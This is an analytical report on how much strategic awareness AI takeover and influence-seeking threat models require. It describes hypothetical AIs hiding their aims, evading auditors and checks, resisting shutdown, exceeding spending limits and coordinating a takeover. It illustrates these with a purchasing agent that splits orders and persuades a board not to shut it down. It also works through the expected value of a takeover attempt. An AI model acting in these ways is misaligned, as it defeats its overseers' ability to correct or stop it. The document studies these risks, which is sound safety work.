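# How much strategic awareness different misaligned-AI threat models require

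## What strategic awareness is and how its breadth can vary

In research on AI risk, strategic awareness means having a model of the world good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power, and using that model in planning. Many arguments that AI could disempower humanity start by assuming systems of this kind, which can be called the awareness premise. A chess program will not plan against its owner, because nothing in the program represents an owner. It is harder to say how much a system would have to understand before it became dangerous, because that depends on the threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm could come about and the conditions each step needs.

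### Misalignment, power-seeking and three properties

The usual definition of misalignment comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which counts an AI system's behaviour as misaligned when it departs from what the designers intended because of a problem with the system's objectives. An AI trader that tries to make money but loses it on a bad forecast is therefore incompetent rather than misaligned. A system that controls an electrical grid would be misaligned if a problem with its objectives led it, in certain storms, to send power only to town A when the designers meant it to supply town B as well, and town B may suffer badly as a result.

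The grid system is still not seeking power in the political sense, which means acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task calls for. It would be seeking power if it broke into other computers to work out better routes to town A, or if it resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it. Carlsmith attributes most of the existential danger to systems that seek power. A system that does not seek power can do harm only with the power it already has, and it will not fight the people who try to stop it.

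He also expects misaligned systems to cross the line fairly often, because power helps with almost any objective. This idea, called instrumental convergence, applies only if the system can see that power would help. Carlsmith therefore builds his six-premise argument around systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, which means pursuing objectives by making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that the models behind the plans are broad and sophisticated enough to capture, fairly accurately, "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over people and the physical environment.

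Carlsmith's rough check is whether a system could predict what would happen if it had more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to keep people from switching it off. A strategically aware planner could predict both about as well as a human can, and would use the same models to make its plans. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, fails this check. It plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so no part of it represents the fact that more computing power might well improve its play. Self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, also fail, because they seemed to combine map-like route planning with short-range traffic prediction.

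### Knowing a fact and planning with it

A system has strategic awareness only if it uses its models in making plans, so a language model can hold a great deal of information about power and still not meet the definition. Carlsmith's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 text predictor, which would qualify only if it used its internal models to generate plans, however sophisticated those models were. Writing a plan is not enough, because a system can produce an excellent business plan on request without choosing its words for their effects. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly observes that language models already had plenty of factual knowledge but did not reliably apply it. It identifies the skill to watch for as the ability to pick out which abstract knowledge is relevant to the system's own situation and act on it.

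Carlsmith's 2025 essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* draws finer distinctions. A system may be able to plan even if planning does not drive its behaviour on a given occasion. When planning does drive its behaviour, the plans it searches through may still not include a "rogue option", his term for a plan to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. A system needs strategic awareness to consider such an option, but a system with that awareness may still not consider one.

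Carlsmith compares this to two ways people fail to consider an option. Most employees have never thought about embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A guiltless sociopath might never think of robbing his elderly neighbour, even though the robbery would benefit him. Carlsmith is much less happy to rely on the second kind of gap, because safety would then depend on a very capable system continuing to make mistakes by its own standards. In the 2021 report he had already granted that training might teach systems to steer away from plans that involve seizing power. He called this "a delicate dance", in which the system's model of the world contains the fact that power would help, but its planning has to keep ignoring that fact.

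Assessing a system's strategic awareness means finding out at least three things: what it can tell an examiner about power, what knowledge it uses when planning, and which plans it considers. A written quiz tests only the first, but threat models that involve deliberate power-seeking depend on the other two.

### Situational awareness

Strategic awareness is closely related to situational awareness, and the similar names make the two easy to confuse. *Taken out of context* (2023) gives the common narrow definition, under which a model is situationally aware if it is aware of being a model and can recognise whether it is in training, testing or deployment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple test in which the system is told to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A system could pass this test every time without knowing things that matter for strategic awareness,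 such as what a budget is for.

Carlsmith's second report, *Scheming AIs* (2023), distinguishes general information about the world from "self-locating" information, which tells a model that it is this model, at this laboratory, in this period. Strategic awareness requires a good deal of general information. How much self-locating information it requires is uncertain, though Carlsmith suspects that the amount may be small. A model could conclude that more power later would serve its goals without knowing which model it is or what year it is. In practice, models will often have both kinds of information. A useful personal assistant has to know the time, whom it is working for and what it can and cannot do, so developers have strong reason to supply such facts.

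Other writers define strategic awareness differently or don't separate it from related concepts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) discusses Carlsmith's strategic awareness alongside situational awareness, which it counts among the preconditions in the overall argument for risk. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) makes "strategic awareness" the fourth of five levels of situational awareness. A system reaches this level by reasoning about what its outputs will mean for its own future existence, modification or deployment. This is narrower than Carlsmith's sense, since a system might reason well about its own retraining and badly about money. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, treats awareness as part of capability, on the grounds that a system that beats the best humans at military, business and political strategy could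 surely model power accurately. That seems right for a superintelligence, but it leaves open what the weaker systems in near-term threat models would need.

The idea is older than Carlsmith's report, which cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a closely related concept. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes an agent that understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers with their own beliefs and goals, and that the wider world can matter to its goals. Once a system has this awareness, if it chooses plans by their consequences, it could be expected to reason that a shutdown would end its work and then look for ways to prevent one. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treats knowledge of the off-switch as a special case of the same awareness.

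Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* suggests that a very rough grasp of the big picture might come before the ability to model things like mobile phones or internet security, and might be enough to motivate a system to protect itself. If so, breadth and detail can vary separately. A system with a broad but crude model might have a reason to want power but be very bad at getting it.

### Three grades of breadth

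Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, but his two questions do not specify how broad a system's view must be. The question about computing power can be answered correctly with "More of my jobs would finish by morning" or with a forecast of how rival companies and governments would react if one system bought up the world's chips. The literature has no settled terms for this breadth, so this report uses "local", "institutional" and "global" as working labels. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) offers a partial precedent by listing situational awareness and political strategy as separate dangerous capabilities. The political strategy entry covers the ability to win influence "not just on a micro-level" but among many actors in a rich social setting.

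To compare the grades, suppose a logistics firm has an AI agent that does its purchasing. The agent orders tyres, fuel and pallets, negotiates with suppliers by email and pays invoices up to a fixed limit. Its developers rewarded it for low unit costs and few shortages, and it now pursues both goals harder than anyone at the firm would want.

Local strategic awareness covers the agent's immediate setting: its task, its permissions and the people it deals with. With this much, the agent could answer questions such as these:

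- Will an order for €9,000 go through without a signature when one for €11,000 will not?
- Which of the two warehouse managers approves rush orders without asking why?
- What happens to open orders if the operator withdraws access to the payment system?

Institutional strategic awareness covers how a whole organisation or market allots authority, money and trust. The questions now concern people the agent may never have dealt with:

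- If purchasing costs fall for three quarters in a row, will the finance director raise the agent's spending limit, and who could object?
- When a supplier disputes an invoice, whose records will the firm believe?
- If the firm became a small tyre dealer's biggest customer, what could the agent then demand?

Global strategic awareness covers the main holders of power in the world and how they would respond to a bid for control:

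- If agents like this one placed most of a country's freight orders and began to hold deliveries back, would the government bargain, seize the computers or take weeks to notice?
- Which states and companies could cut off the agent's electricity and chips, and how fast could they agree to do it?

A system need not reach these grades in order. *Scheming AIs* points out that language models absorb huge amounts of general information from their training text. That text contains little about who signs for pallets at one particular firm, so the purchasing agent might explain sanctions policy well and still send its rush order to the wrong manager. By Carlsmith's definition, its knowledge of sanctions policy counts as strategic awareness only if the agent uses it in planning.

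A model's grade can also change with how it is deployed. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), evaluators have to consider a model's abilities together with the tools, permissions and support available in use, and a deployment may gain new tools or responsibilities after the first evaluation. If the purchasing agent gets access to the finance department's mail, for example, it may understand much more of the firm even though the underlying model hasn't changed.

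### Testing a threat model step by step

Existing comparisons of threat models mostly vary factors other than strategic awareness. Three variables are enough to distinguish the seven prominent AI takeover scenarios that existed by 2021: whether capabilities jump suddenly, how many systems take over, and whether the developers trained for the wrong objective or the system learned a different objective from the one they trained for. All seven scenarios involve highly agentic, generally capable AI, so comparing them cannot show whether less agentic or less general AI could also take over. Takeovers by agentic but narrow systems had received very little discussion by then.

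Misaligned-AI scenarios seem to require very different kinds of strategic awareness. In one, a single system rapidly becomes superintelligent and overcomes everyone else, so it would need to know what armies do. In another, many systems gradually take over police work, manufacturing and the running of companies, each pursuing some measurable stand-in for what people want, such as fewer reported crimes. These systems are very capable and would presumably understand governments, but that doesn't show that the scenario requires them to.

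More recent reviews do not settle the question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts do not agree on exactly what combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists relevant properties from published threat models, including agency, self-preservation, power-seeking and situational awareness, and treats agency as integral to all of those models. Such a list is a sensible guide to what evaluators should measure, but it does not show at which step of a given scenario each property matters.

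One way to find out is to take the knowledge away and see what breaks:

1. Write down the steps of the threat model in order.
2. For each step, ask what must be known for it to succeed.
3. Remove that knowledge from the AI system and leave everything else as it was.
4. See whether the step now fails, or whether trial and error, human delegates or other systems can supply what is missing.

Suppose the purchasing agent ends up controlling far more of the firm's money than anyone intended. It first splits large orders so that each part stays below the signature limit. Costs fall, and the finance director raises the limit. The firm then lets its human buyers go, leaving nobody else who knows the suppliers. When a new auditor proposes shutting the agent down, the agent talks the board out of it.

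An agent can learn to split orders without knowing about the limit. Large orders stall and small ones go through, so an agent that learns from results will learn to place small ones. Something similar happened in an experiment that Carlsmith discusses, in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek. The agents were rewarded only for hiding or finding, yet the hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them in place before the seekers could use them. They hardly needed a theory of why ramps matter, and it is unclear how much planning they did.

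The next two steps depend on institutional knowledge, but the finance director and the board already have it and act for their own reasons. At the last step, the agent faces the auditor. It has only one attempt, with no earlier audit to learn from, and is shut down if it fails. Unless someone at the firm defends it unprompted, it has to predict how the board will weigh what the auditor says against falling costs. This threat model therefore requires the agent to have institutional awareness at that step, and perhaps only there.

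Trial and error can replace foresight only where attempts are plentiful, results come back quickly and the system survives its failures. Carlsmith makes the converse point that planning is most useful in complex, novel environments with few chances to experiment. If the firm announced on Friday that a lower limit applied from Monday, an agent with a usable model of the rule would change its orders on Monday morning, whereas one that had only learned the habit by trial and error would change them after the first few were rejected.

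Strategic awareness can belong to a combination of systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several programs. One predicts earnings, another proposes plans, a third predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides it into tasks. None of them needs to be strategically aware, but together they may be. A threat model that relies on such a combination requires no less strategic awareness than one in which a single component holds all the knowledge. The requirement falls only when people or systems outside the planner, acting for their own reasons, supply what it lacks. The threat model then has to explain why they would do so.

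## Sudden takeover by a single plan

In the best-known account of AI takeover, one misaligned system becomes far more capable than anyone else, hides its aims until it can win, and then seizes control of the world in a single attempt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his version, the system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to overcome all opposition. The system must understand a great deal to carry out such a plan, but some stages require much more understanding than others.

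### The classic scenario and a slower variant

In the usual account, the advantage comes from a hard takeoff, which Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, describes as a rise to superhuman intelligence so quick that humans soon lose any ability to control the system. Bostrom credits such an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) summarizes these as the abilities to improve itself, break into software, manipulate people, make money quickly, develop new weapons, and plan well enough to avoid any takeover attempt that humans might detect and stop. Of these, planning depends most directly on strategic awareness.

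Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a recent version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think even an AI comparable to a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think faster than people and work without breaks. They don't claim to know how the AI would win, but compare it to the chess engine Stockfish, which will beat any human even though nobody can predict its moves.

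The comparison with Stockfish is useful, but it obscures how much awareness a takeover would require. Stockfish needs no information beyond the board because nothing else affects the game. Governments, armies and other AI systems can all affect a takeover, so a system as good at takeover as Stockfish is at chess would need to model them. A critical review of the book in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed as one of three questions the book leaves open.

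Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a soft takeoff, where AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but moves 10 to 100 times faster. He reasoned that a 30-year technological lead during the Industrial Revolution would probably have been enough to take over the world, so a 3-year lead should be enough at 10 times the speed, and a lead of about four months at 100 times. Leads of that size are fairly common in technology today.

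Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) withdrew his earlier argument because it had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 of them a year. The company is three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times as fast, the rivals need less than four months to catch up, and the company would have to hoard 3,000 ideas to stay three years ahead. It might manage that if it made most of its discoveries itself. But Kokotajlo concluded that if most of its progress comes from published work that its rivals can also read, keeping the three-year lead would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

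He still thought the outcome possible, for instance if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research when the takeoff began. In his scenario, the corporation's own AI systems had already taken it over, and it went on to capture the US government through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery" rather than war. This route needs a smaller technical lead than open conflict but much more knowledge of politics.

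### What each stage requires

In both versions, the system has to appear cooperative while it is weak, judge when to act, defeat anyone who resists, and then keep control without human help. We can see where the plan depends on broad knowledge by imagining that the system lacks it at each stage.

An AI needs very little strategic awareness to appear cooperative. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains how training alone might produce this behaviour. A system that tampers with a server to make its results look better will get a low score if humans find out. Further training might teach it to stop tampering, or to tamper only where no human will ever notice, and Christiano thinks it is unclear which. Its developers would see good behaviour in both cases. A system that learns to hide its tampering has to know how people check its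 work, which is local strategic awareness, but it could know nothing about armies or governments. It needs wider awareness only if it is behaving well because it is waiting for a better opportunity, and even then a crude expectation of being stronger later might be enough.

A narrow system would have trouble judging when to act. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mainly distinguishes between a weaker AI that "does not correctly perceive itself as having a realistic option" of killing everyone and a stronger one that does. If the stronger AI lost its knowledge of the world's main powers, it could no longer tell whether it had that option, and it might wait indefinitely or act years too early. People could tell it how strong its opponents are, but it could hardly ask them whether to act now without revealing its intentions.

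The same supplement explains that developers cannot simply stage a fake opportunity for takeover and see what the system does, because an AI that falls for the trick is less perceptive than the one they are worried about. This seems right, but it also means that such tests should work best on systems with a poor picture of the world, which are the ones most likely to misjudge when to act.

The third stage, prevailing over opposition, requires skill with people and organisations as well as knowledge of them. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025), a LessWrong essay, argues that AI becomes dangerous when it is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategy, which includes predicting and persuading individuals and groups, building coalitions, and adjusting plans over years. Other weaknesses matter less, since an AI that could not solve a Rubik's cube could pay somebody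 who can. But without a model of its opponents, it would not know whom to pay or who might threaten it. The essay also treats strategic power as dependent on circumstances, so a brilliant strategist confined to a laptop with no money would not count as dangerous in this sense.

Keeping control without human help requires a different kind of breadth. Ajeya Cotra, of the evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss it in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing after every human had died, by running the mines, power plants, chip factories and robots it needs. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this point within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

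Lee and Cotra disagree partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart production, because particular workers know which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by experiment. Trial and error might supply the missing knowledge, as long as the systems still have power while they experiment.

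A system could avoid the problem by keeping people alive to do the physical work. Lee can imagine an AI directing humans through cameras and earpieces, but he thinks it would need tens of millions of them and doubts that they would put up with it. The AI would then have to govern a large and unwilling population. Whether or not it keeps people alive, it has to work out how the physical work will get done before it acts, because defeating every army would not be enough if it then could not repair its own chip factories.

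### Why a single attempt calls for breadth

A system cannot correct a takeover plan by trial and error as a purchasing agent can with its orders. If it tries to take over the world and fails, its developers will probably shut it down, retrain it or watch it far more closely. If it misjudged how quickly two distant governments would cooperate, for example, it would learn this too late to correct the plan.

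Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about the people trying to align AI, who will have to rely on methods they could test only on weaker systems. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates it with Mars Observer, a space probe that probably exploded because a valve had leaked vapour into its fuel lines during an 11-month flight. Its engineers had experience from earlier probes and could test equipment on Earth, but they still missed the leak. An AI planning a takeover faces the same difficulty, because its plan has never run in the conditions where it has to work. A superintelligence might be much better at first attempts than human engineers are, but largely because it would have a more accurate model of the things it could not test.

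People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) gives the moon landing as an example, and attributes such successes to earlier work in safer but similar settings. An AI could practise parts of its plan this way too, since ordinary work offers plenty of chances to negotiate and write software. It would have much more trouble rehearsing how a nuclear-armed state would react to a real bid for control. Similarly, Luisa Rodriguez notes in a summary of a discussion of AI and nuclear deterrence that a country cannot test a first strike on its actual target, which makes near-certainty extremely hard to reach even with AI's help.

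All this assumes that the system can't try again after it fails. But defenders would miss some failures and forgive others. The more of these there are, the more the system can learn from experience and the less it has to know in advance.

### When an attempt pays

An AI that understands its opportunities to take over still needs a reason to try. Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for going rogue into agency, motivation and incentives. The AI has to make plans, consider a rogue option, and be consistent enough to carry out the plan it chose. It also has to care about results in the world over a period long enough to gain power and use it. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little use for computing power that would take a day to steal.

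Carlsmith thinks people neglect the role of incentives. For an AI to go rogue, power has to be useful to it, and going rogue also has to look better than its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has to weigh how much she wants the money if it means a life on the run, how much she minds lying and stealing, how bad it would be to get caught, and how content she is with her job. She also has to estimate her chance of success, which Carlsmith sets at about 50%.

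For an AI that maximises expected value, the comparison comes down to one inequality. If *p* is the probability of success and *V* is how much the system values an outcome, an attempt pays when

*p* · *V*(success) + (1 − *p*) · *V*(failure) > *V*(best alternative).

Suppose success is worth 100 to the system, failure 0, and carrying on with its ordinary work 60. An attempt is then worth 100*p*, so *p* has to exceed 0.6. Changing the values moves the threshold a long way:

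| Situation | *V*(success) | *V*(failure) | *V*(best alternative) | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0.60 |
| The system strongly fears getting caught | 100 | −100 | 60 | 0.80 |
| It dislikes the deception involved | 80 | 0 | 60 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary work satisfies it less | 100 | 0 | 20 | 0.20 |
| Failure costs it little | 100 | 50 | 60 | 0.20 |

The values come from the system itself, but *p* depends on the world, so the system needs a global model to estimate it. Suppose it estimates a 95% chance of staying undetected until it acts and, if it does stay undetected, an 80% chance that governments will respond too slowly. Multiplying the two gives 0.76, so in the starting case it should go ahead. Now suppose that other companies' AI systems could also stop it, and that there is only a 70% chance they won't intervene. The true value of *p* is then about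 0.53, which makes the attempt a mistake, but a system that had never considered those other AIs would still make it.

Missing knowledge can make an AI more dangerous as well as less. A system will attempt a takeover only if it believes its chances are good enough, but that belief can be wrong because its actual chances depend on what its opponents do. A system with a crude model of the world might cause great harm in a takeover bid that was unlikely to succeed. Another might have a 90% chance of success, estimate it at 30%, and never try. For a planned takeover to be both attempted and likely to work, the system's estimate has to be roughly right, or wrong in a way that doesn't affect the outcome.

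Luck could make up for some ignorance if there were enough attempts. If twenty badly informed systems each had an independent 5% chance of success, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one succeeded. But this calculation assumes that defenders learn nothing from earlier attempts, and they would probably notice failed takeovers and learn from them.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument is persuasive largely because it assumes takeover would be easy. When success is nearly certain, the system can ignore how bad failure would be. If it has many routes, it can probably find one that avoids whatever it dislikes doing. It then needs only a slight preference for ruling the world over its best alternative. An easy takeover also leaves more room for error in the system's estimate of *p*, its chance of success. If the true value is 0.99 and the threshold for attempting takeover is 0.6,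 even a rough picture of the opposition will probably lead to the right decision.

### Could a narrower understanding be enough?

That margin for error suggests that a system with a large enough technical lead might not need political understanding. It might not need to know how a cabinet makes decisions, because no cabinet decision could stop the takeover. The lead might even be limited to one ability. In one variant of the soft-takeoff story, the system has a single exceptional ability that society cannot defend against, and is otherwise only slightly ahead of its rivals.

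A technical lead reduces how much the system has to know about politics, but it still has to know what its opponents can do, including opponents who also have AI. Carlsmith points out that by the time the first superintelligence arrives, somewhat weaker systems will already have been working on cybersecurity and monitoring, with some of that work aimed at the superintelligence itself. It will need a technical lead over those systems too. Gaining that lead may take money, equipment and years of human cooperation. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* concedes that an AI could in principle become very good at AI research without becoming a superhuman strategist, since it might get little practice with real people, but does not consider this plausible.

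An AI might also need less skill to take over if humans defend themselves badly. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, Kendiukhov (2026) argues that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI because they assume that humanity will put up a reasonable defence. The essay collects incidents that suggest it might not. At OpenAI, a bug reversed the sign of a reward and training pushed the model towards the most sexually explicit text it could produce. The team was asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. A director of alignment at Meta had to run to her computer to stop an agent that was deleting her email. Kendiukhov also imagines governments ordering companies to switch off safety measures, developers rejecting an alignment technique because it raises costs by 2%, and people openly helping an AI that they know to be misaligned. If the defence were that poor, systems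 only slightly above human level might be able to take over.

The argument is strongest on the consequences of failure. If people dismiss a failed attempt as a glitch, the system survives and can try again, so it can use trial and error, which the classic scenario rules out. In the last row of the table, a mild response to failure cuts the required probability from 0.6 to 0.2. Helpful humans might also supply some of the strategy, which matters for other threat models too.

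The incidents are weaker evidence about a final bid for control. They show people being careless with faults that looked small or that nobody had yet noticed. An AI that relied on the same carelessness would still have to predict whether governments and companies all over the world would stay careless once the danger was obvious. Readers who replied to the essay suggested that less capable systems might cause disasters bad enough to disrupt chip production or AI research but not bad enough to kill everyone, and that a near miss might make organisations much more careful. Low human competence therefore makes damaging attempts by less aware AIs more likely, but it does less to explain a successful takeover.

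Perhaps no single system needs to understand the whole situation. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and perhaps 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Such a group might outmatch humanity even if no member were superintelligent. Christiano considers a single AI scheming alone less likely than a world in which AI systems run factories, trade, enforce the law and monitor one another. He thinks that if all of them wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed, and together they would know a great deal about how the world works.

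They would still have to turn that knowledge into a joint plan, and each member would have to judge, possibly wrongly, whether the others will join in. Carlsmith calls this a "coordination DSA" (decisive strategic advantage) and suggests that keeping AI systems from communicating in ways humans cannot follow might prevent it. He distinguishes it from a "correlation DSA", in which many systems seek power at around the same time without any agreement and humans still end up disempowered. Correlated failures can require much less awareness from each system, but they do not involve a single plan.

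### Global vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith groups all these cases under what he calls global vulnerability conditions. In such a condition, humanity keeps control only because its efforts to restrict AI systems are working, because the systems choose not to seek power, or through some mixture of the two. "Global" refers to the stakes, so an AI that could sabotage its own retraining but could not escape or take over would create only a local vulnerability.

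Global vulnerability conditions vary in how many AI systems would have to go rogue, whether they would have to cooperate, and how likely they would be to succeed. A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, because it needs no allies and can expect to win. Carlsmith thinks the world may well avoid that case, but mainly by using powerful AIs to keep one another in check. Humanity would then depend on those AIs not joining forces or going rogue separately. He expects the default path to superintelligence to lead to some kind of global vulnerability condition.

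Carlsmith defines a global vulnerability condition by what AI systems could do if nobody restrained them, whether or not they have realised it. Humanity could therefore enter this condition while the systems still had too narrow a view to recognise their opportunity, and their ignorance would for a time help keep people safe. Developers could try to preserve that ignorance, and Carlsmith thinks AI without much strategic awareness could still do a large amount of useful work. But he also expects any planner smarter than humans to understand by default how it could gain power and what it could do with it.

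## AI systems that seek influence inside institutions

An AI system might also gain power gradually because the companies and government agencies that use it find it useful. In the second part of *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano describes how this could still end in a sudden loss of control. He starts from influence-seeking patterns, meaning any that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. In his story, training produces AI systems of this kind, which gain influence by doing good work and outlast efforts to remove them. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed at once, and they stop cooperating.

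A corrupt bureaucrat needs to know his own ministry well, including which forms nobody reads and who owes him a favour, but he doesn't need a theory of world politics. If AI systems that seek influence inside institutions are similar, much of Christiano's scenario requires less strategic awareness than a planned takeover. However, Christiano also assumes that the systems understand the world in detail, so the comparison may not hold at every stage.

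### Gaining a foothold

Machine learning searches through huge numbers of policies, or ways of choosing actions, and keeps those that score well. Christiano argues that once some policies understand the world well enough, any that seek influence will also score well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. He doesn't know how often training would find such policies. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. But training modifies successful policies gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

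Training can favour a pattern of thinking that gains influence even if the pattern contains no idea of influence. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a way to predict this by working out which actions a pattern would choose, and then how far those actions would cause the pattern to have influence once the AI is deployed. A habit of reaching for rubbish whenever it is in view could do well on this measure. Most organisms spread in much the same way, without any understanding of what they are doing.

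Christiano's argument concerns policies that seek influence, which need some strategic awareness. A policy that could not predict that good work leads to influence would have no reason to work well, and training would probably remove it. But it needs only local strategic awareness, which here means predicting how people will judge its work and what happens to systems that do badly.

Once deployed, an influence-seeking system might provide services that earn money, make reasonable policy recommendations so that people consult it more, or help people feel happy. It may need little strategy of its own, because the institution can give it more authority, as the finance director did by raising the purchasing agent's spending limit. If the agent had institutional awareness, it could gain influence faster, for instance by taking over the supplier records to make itself hard to replace. Without that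 awareness, it would still gain influence wherever good results happened to bring greater authority.

### Outlasting the checks

Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems". These work only if the suppressor knows or understands something that the influence-seeker does not. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, then seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Once the influence-seekers can outthink the immune system, they can avoid detection and perhaps corrupt it. People could automate the immune system to keep up, but then it would face the same pressure towards influence-seeking.

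A system may need only narrow knowledge, not great general capability, to outthink its overseers. To get fraud past an auditor, the purchasing agent has to know which invoices she samples. She could understand economics, law and the rest of the company far better than the agent does and still miss the fraud.

Some systems could survive checks without knowing about them. If developers remove every system that fails a certain test, those left will be the ones that the test doesn't catch, for whatever reason. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way. Unaware systems are less likely to survive when the checks keep changing, because one that passed last year's audit by luck may fail this year's. A system that can predict what a new auditor will look for has a better chance. So the awareness a system needs at this stage depends partly on how often the checks change.

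*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques across seven failure modes to see how much their failures overlap. It notes that combining techniques adds no protection if they all fail in the same ways. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of influence-seeking systems. One system in a thousand gets past all three if their errors are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same systems, because exploiting one blind spot is then enough to evade every check.

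Some failures would be visible. Christiano imagines an automated company absconding with its money, or a law-enforcement system seizing resources and defending itself when people try to decommission it. He expects people to understand the general danger but to find it hard to measure and expensive to fix, so they might not act until they had a clear warning. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that could serve as that warning.

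### When people can no longer recover

Christiano expects society to reach a point where it could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. He argues that influence-seeking systems would then stop cooperating, because they would have more to gain from securing influence after the catastrophe than from staying on good terms with existing institutions. He thinks the catastrophe would probably happen during a war, a natural disaster, a serious cyberattack or another period when society was already vulnerable.

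On one reading, each system changes its behaviour because it works out that recovery has become impossible, which requires global strategic awareness. The purchasing agent would have to judge whether governments, armies and other companies could restore order without their automated systems. It would also have to predict whether enough other AI systems would stop cooperating, since a system that defected alone might soon be shut down. A later review of the essay describes the scenario as a piecemeal version, carried out by different systems across society, of the classic "treacherous turn", in which a lone AI switches from cooperation to takeover. If so, each system faces much the same timing problem as the lone AI.

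Christiano's description of the catastrophe itself suggests that it requires less strategic awareness, because none of the systems involved has to know anything about the state of the world. A few automated systems go wrong in response to a local shock, which makes the shock worse. Other systems then face conditions further from those they were trained on and start to fail as well, and frightened people also make mistakes.

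A simple model shows how little strategic awareness AI systems would need to fail together. Suppose there are 100 automated systems, and each fails once a certain number of the others have failed. The first fails on its own, the second after one other failure, the third after two, and so on. A single fault then causes all 100 to fail, although each system responds only to the number of failures around it. If the second system failed only after two others had, the cascade would stop at the first. Whether failures spread depends on how the systems are connected and how many failures each can tolerate, and hardly at all on how intelligent the systems are.

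This second reading explains how the catastrophe begins, but not why it would be permanent. Electricity grids also fail in cascades, and engineers repair them. Christiano argues that this catastrophe would leave behind powerful influence-seeking systems that are probably too sophisticated for people to get rid of. A system that has only broken down has no reason to resist repair, so at least some of these systems would have to aim to keep the influence they had gained and understand who could take it away.

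The two readings can be combined. Suppose the purchasing agent behaves well only while an auditor checks its invoices. During a national emergency, the auditor stops answering messages. The agent doesn't know why, but the same emergency occupies auditors everywhere, so thousands of other systems lose their supervision in the same week and react in the same way. This would be what Carlsmith calls correlation without coordination. Local awareness is enough to start it, because each system only has to notice that its own supervisor has stopped checking.

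But such a system would also misbehave during a long holiday weekend or a minor server failure, when people could easily recover, so they would get plenty of warnings. If they responded by retraining or replacing the systems that misbehaved, the remaining influence-seekers would tend to be those that could tell a holiday from a collapsing state. Competent suppression would therefore raise the level of awareness a system needs at the last stage. If suppression were careless, much narrower systems could still pose the threat.

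The readings also call for different precautions. If the systems have to judge that recovery is impossible, it would help to keep them ignorant of world affairs and to test how well they understand the subject. If a cascade can start from local reactions, their ignorance offers little protection, and people would do better to keep manual backups and stop one system's failure from spreading to the next. Christiano thinks that unaided humans could hardly withstand a cascading failure without a large effort to depend less on brittle machines, and that this effort might be very expensive.

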